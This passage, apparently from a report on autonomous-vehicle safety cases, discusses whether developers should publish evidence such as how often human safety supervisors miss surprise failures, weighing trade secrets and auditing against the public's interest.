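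All four frameworks show how an argument is structured, but none includes the evidence needed to settle a claim about supervisors, such as the number of surprise trials, the number of misses, and how long the participants had gone without a failure. In GSN terms, the companies have published the goals (claims) but not the solutions (evidence), so a reader can spot a missing claim but cannot tell whether the published ones are true.

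Independent audits fill a little of that gap. Waymo says that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, audited its remote assistance programme in 2025 against an AVSC practice. Such an audit can confirm that a company trains its assistants and follows its own rules. To support G10, an auditor would also have to re-examine a sample of the assistants' real answers and publish the error rate.

### The dispute over publication

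The simplest reason for a company to publish its safety case, even an excellent one, is that people who share the road with a test vehicle did not agree to take part in the test. Outside readers may also notice problems that insiders have stopped seeing. If Uber had published how rarely its managers checked the recordings of supervisors, somebody might have objected before the fatal crash in March 2018.

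Developers have several reasons for keeping evidence private. Waymo treats the frequency of help requests as a trade secret and argues that the raw number is misleading. Companies in California made a similar complaint about disengagement reports. Disclosure could also make safety cases less complete, because a good safety case records reasons for doubt, and engineers may write down fewer of them if lawyers expect every one to appear in court.

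These reasons apply more to some parts of the argument than to others. The list of automation failures behind G6 reveals a lot about how T's software works, so a rival could learn from it. A criminal might too, if the list showed how to make T overlook a person. The developer could reasonably show that list only to a regulator or an auditor. The evidence for G4 and G5 is about people. For example, the fact that supervisors missed 1 of 30 surprise failures reveals almost nothing about the software.

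The objection that numbers mislead is a good reason to publish the definitions with them. A useful disclosure for T could fit in a paragraph: 30 supervisors each faced one silent failure on a closed track in daylight, after at least two months without a dangerous failure, and one of them missed it, where a miss is any response too late to avoid the dummy. A reader could then work out that the 95% upper limit on the miss probability is about 15%, and see that the trials did not test supervisors in rain.

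A company that has to publish its supervisors' miss rate has an incentive to make them look excellent by staging easy failures, such as a dummy in a bright jacket on an empty road. To prevent this, an outside auditor can choose the failures from the confidential list and the day each supervisor faces one.
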